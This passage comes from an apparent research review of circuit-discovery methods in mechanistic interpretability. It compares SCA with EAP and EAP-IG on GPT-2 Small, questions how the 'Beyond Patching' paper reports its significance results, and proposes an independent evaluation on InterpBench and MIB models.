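Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They patched the highest-ranked attention heads together and measured how quickly the task metric moved from its clean value towards its corrupted one. On the six GPT-2 tasks they show in detail, SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. On four of these tasks, including naming capitals, it did better than both within the top ten heads. On IOI, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belong to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand.

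If these results hold up, a method can find useful heads without accurately estimating the effect of any patch. But the ranking comparison doesn't show that SCA is more stable than EAP-IG. A direct test would apply both methods to two separate sets of paraphrases and compare how much their rankings change. Zhang and colleagues do report how much the gradients vary with wording. The average distance between the gradients for paraphrases of one example is 13% to 81% of the distance between those for different examples, depending on the task. The 81% is for a task about the colours of objects, where rewording an example changes the gradients almost as much as switching to a different example.

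SCA also sorts components by how widely tasks share them. Nine components in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small affected all 12 tasks, while the more specialised heads were mostly in layers 7 to 11. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that much of a typical task circuit is general-purpose, and suggests that removing the shared components first would make circuits more specific.

The evidence for the specialised heads is less clear than the text of *Beyond Patching* implies. Zhang and colleagues write that two heads for comparing numbers had no significant effect on the ten unrelated tasks, but their table marks significant negative effects on four of them. The change on IOI was −0.50, larger in magnitude than the gains of 0.32 and 0.40 on the number tasks.

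### Models with known circuits

None of these experiments separates accurate scores from useful ones, because nobody knows the complete circuit of a trained language model for certain. InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is a set of semi-synthetic transformers for evaluating interpretability methods. When the circuit is known in advance, researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges as well as whether its circuit performs well. Zhang and Wang cite InterpBench but don't report results on it.

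An independent group could score the same edges in each model with activation patching, one- and five-step HVP corrections, EAP-IG and GIM. For each method, the group would report CPR, CMD, the error in isolated effects, and the share of true edges found at several cut-offs. Repeating the scoring on separate samples of prompts would give error bars.

If accuracy on single edges matters most, activation patching should find the most true edges, with the five-step correction close behind. If interactions matter more, EAP-IG or GIM should do better, especially in circuits where either of two components is enough on its own. If a method had a high CPR but found few true edges, that would show that CPR measures something other than recovery of the mechanism.

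A semi-synthetic model may have less redundancy than a trained language model, which would favour isolated effects. The group should therefore also run activation patching on MIB's GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B settings, where patching is known to be feasible, using the same code and prompts as the corrections.
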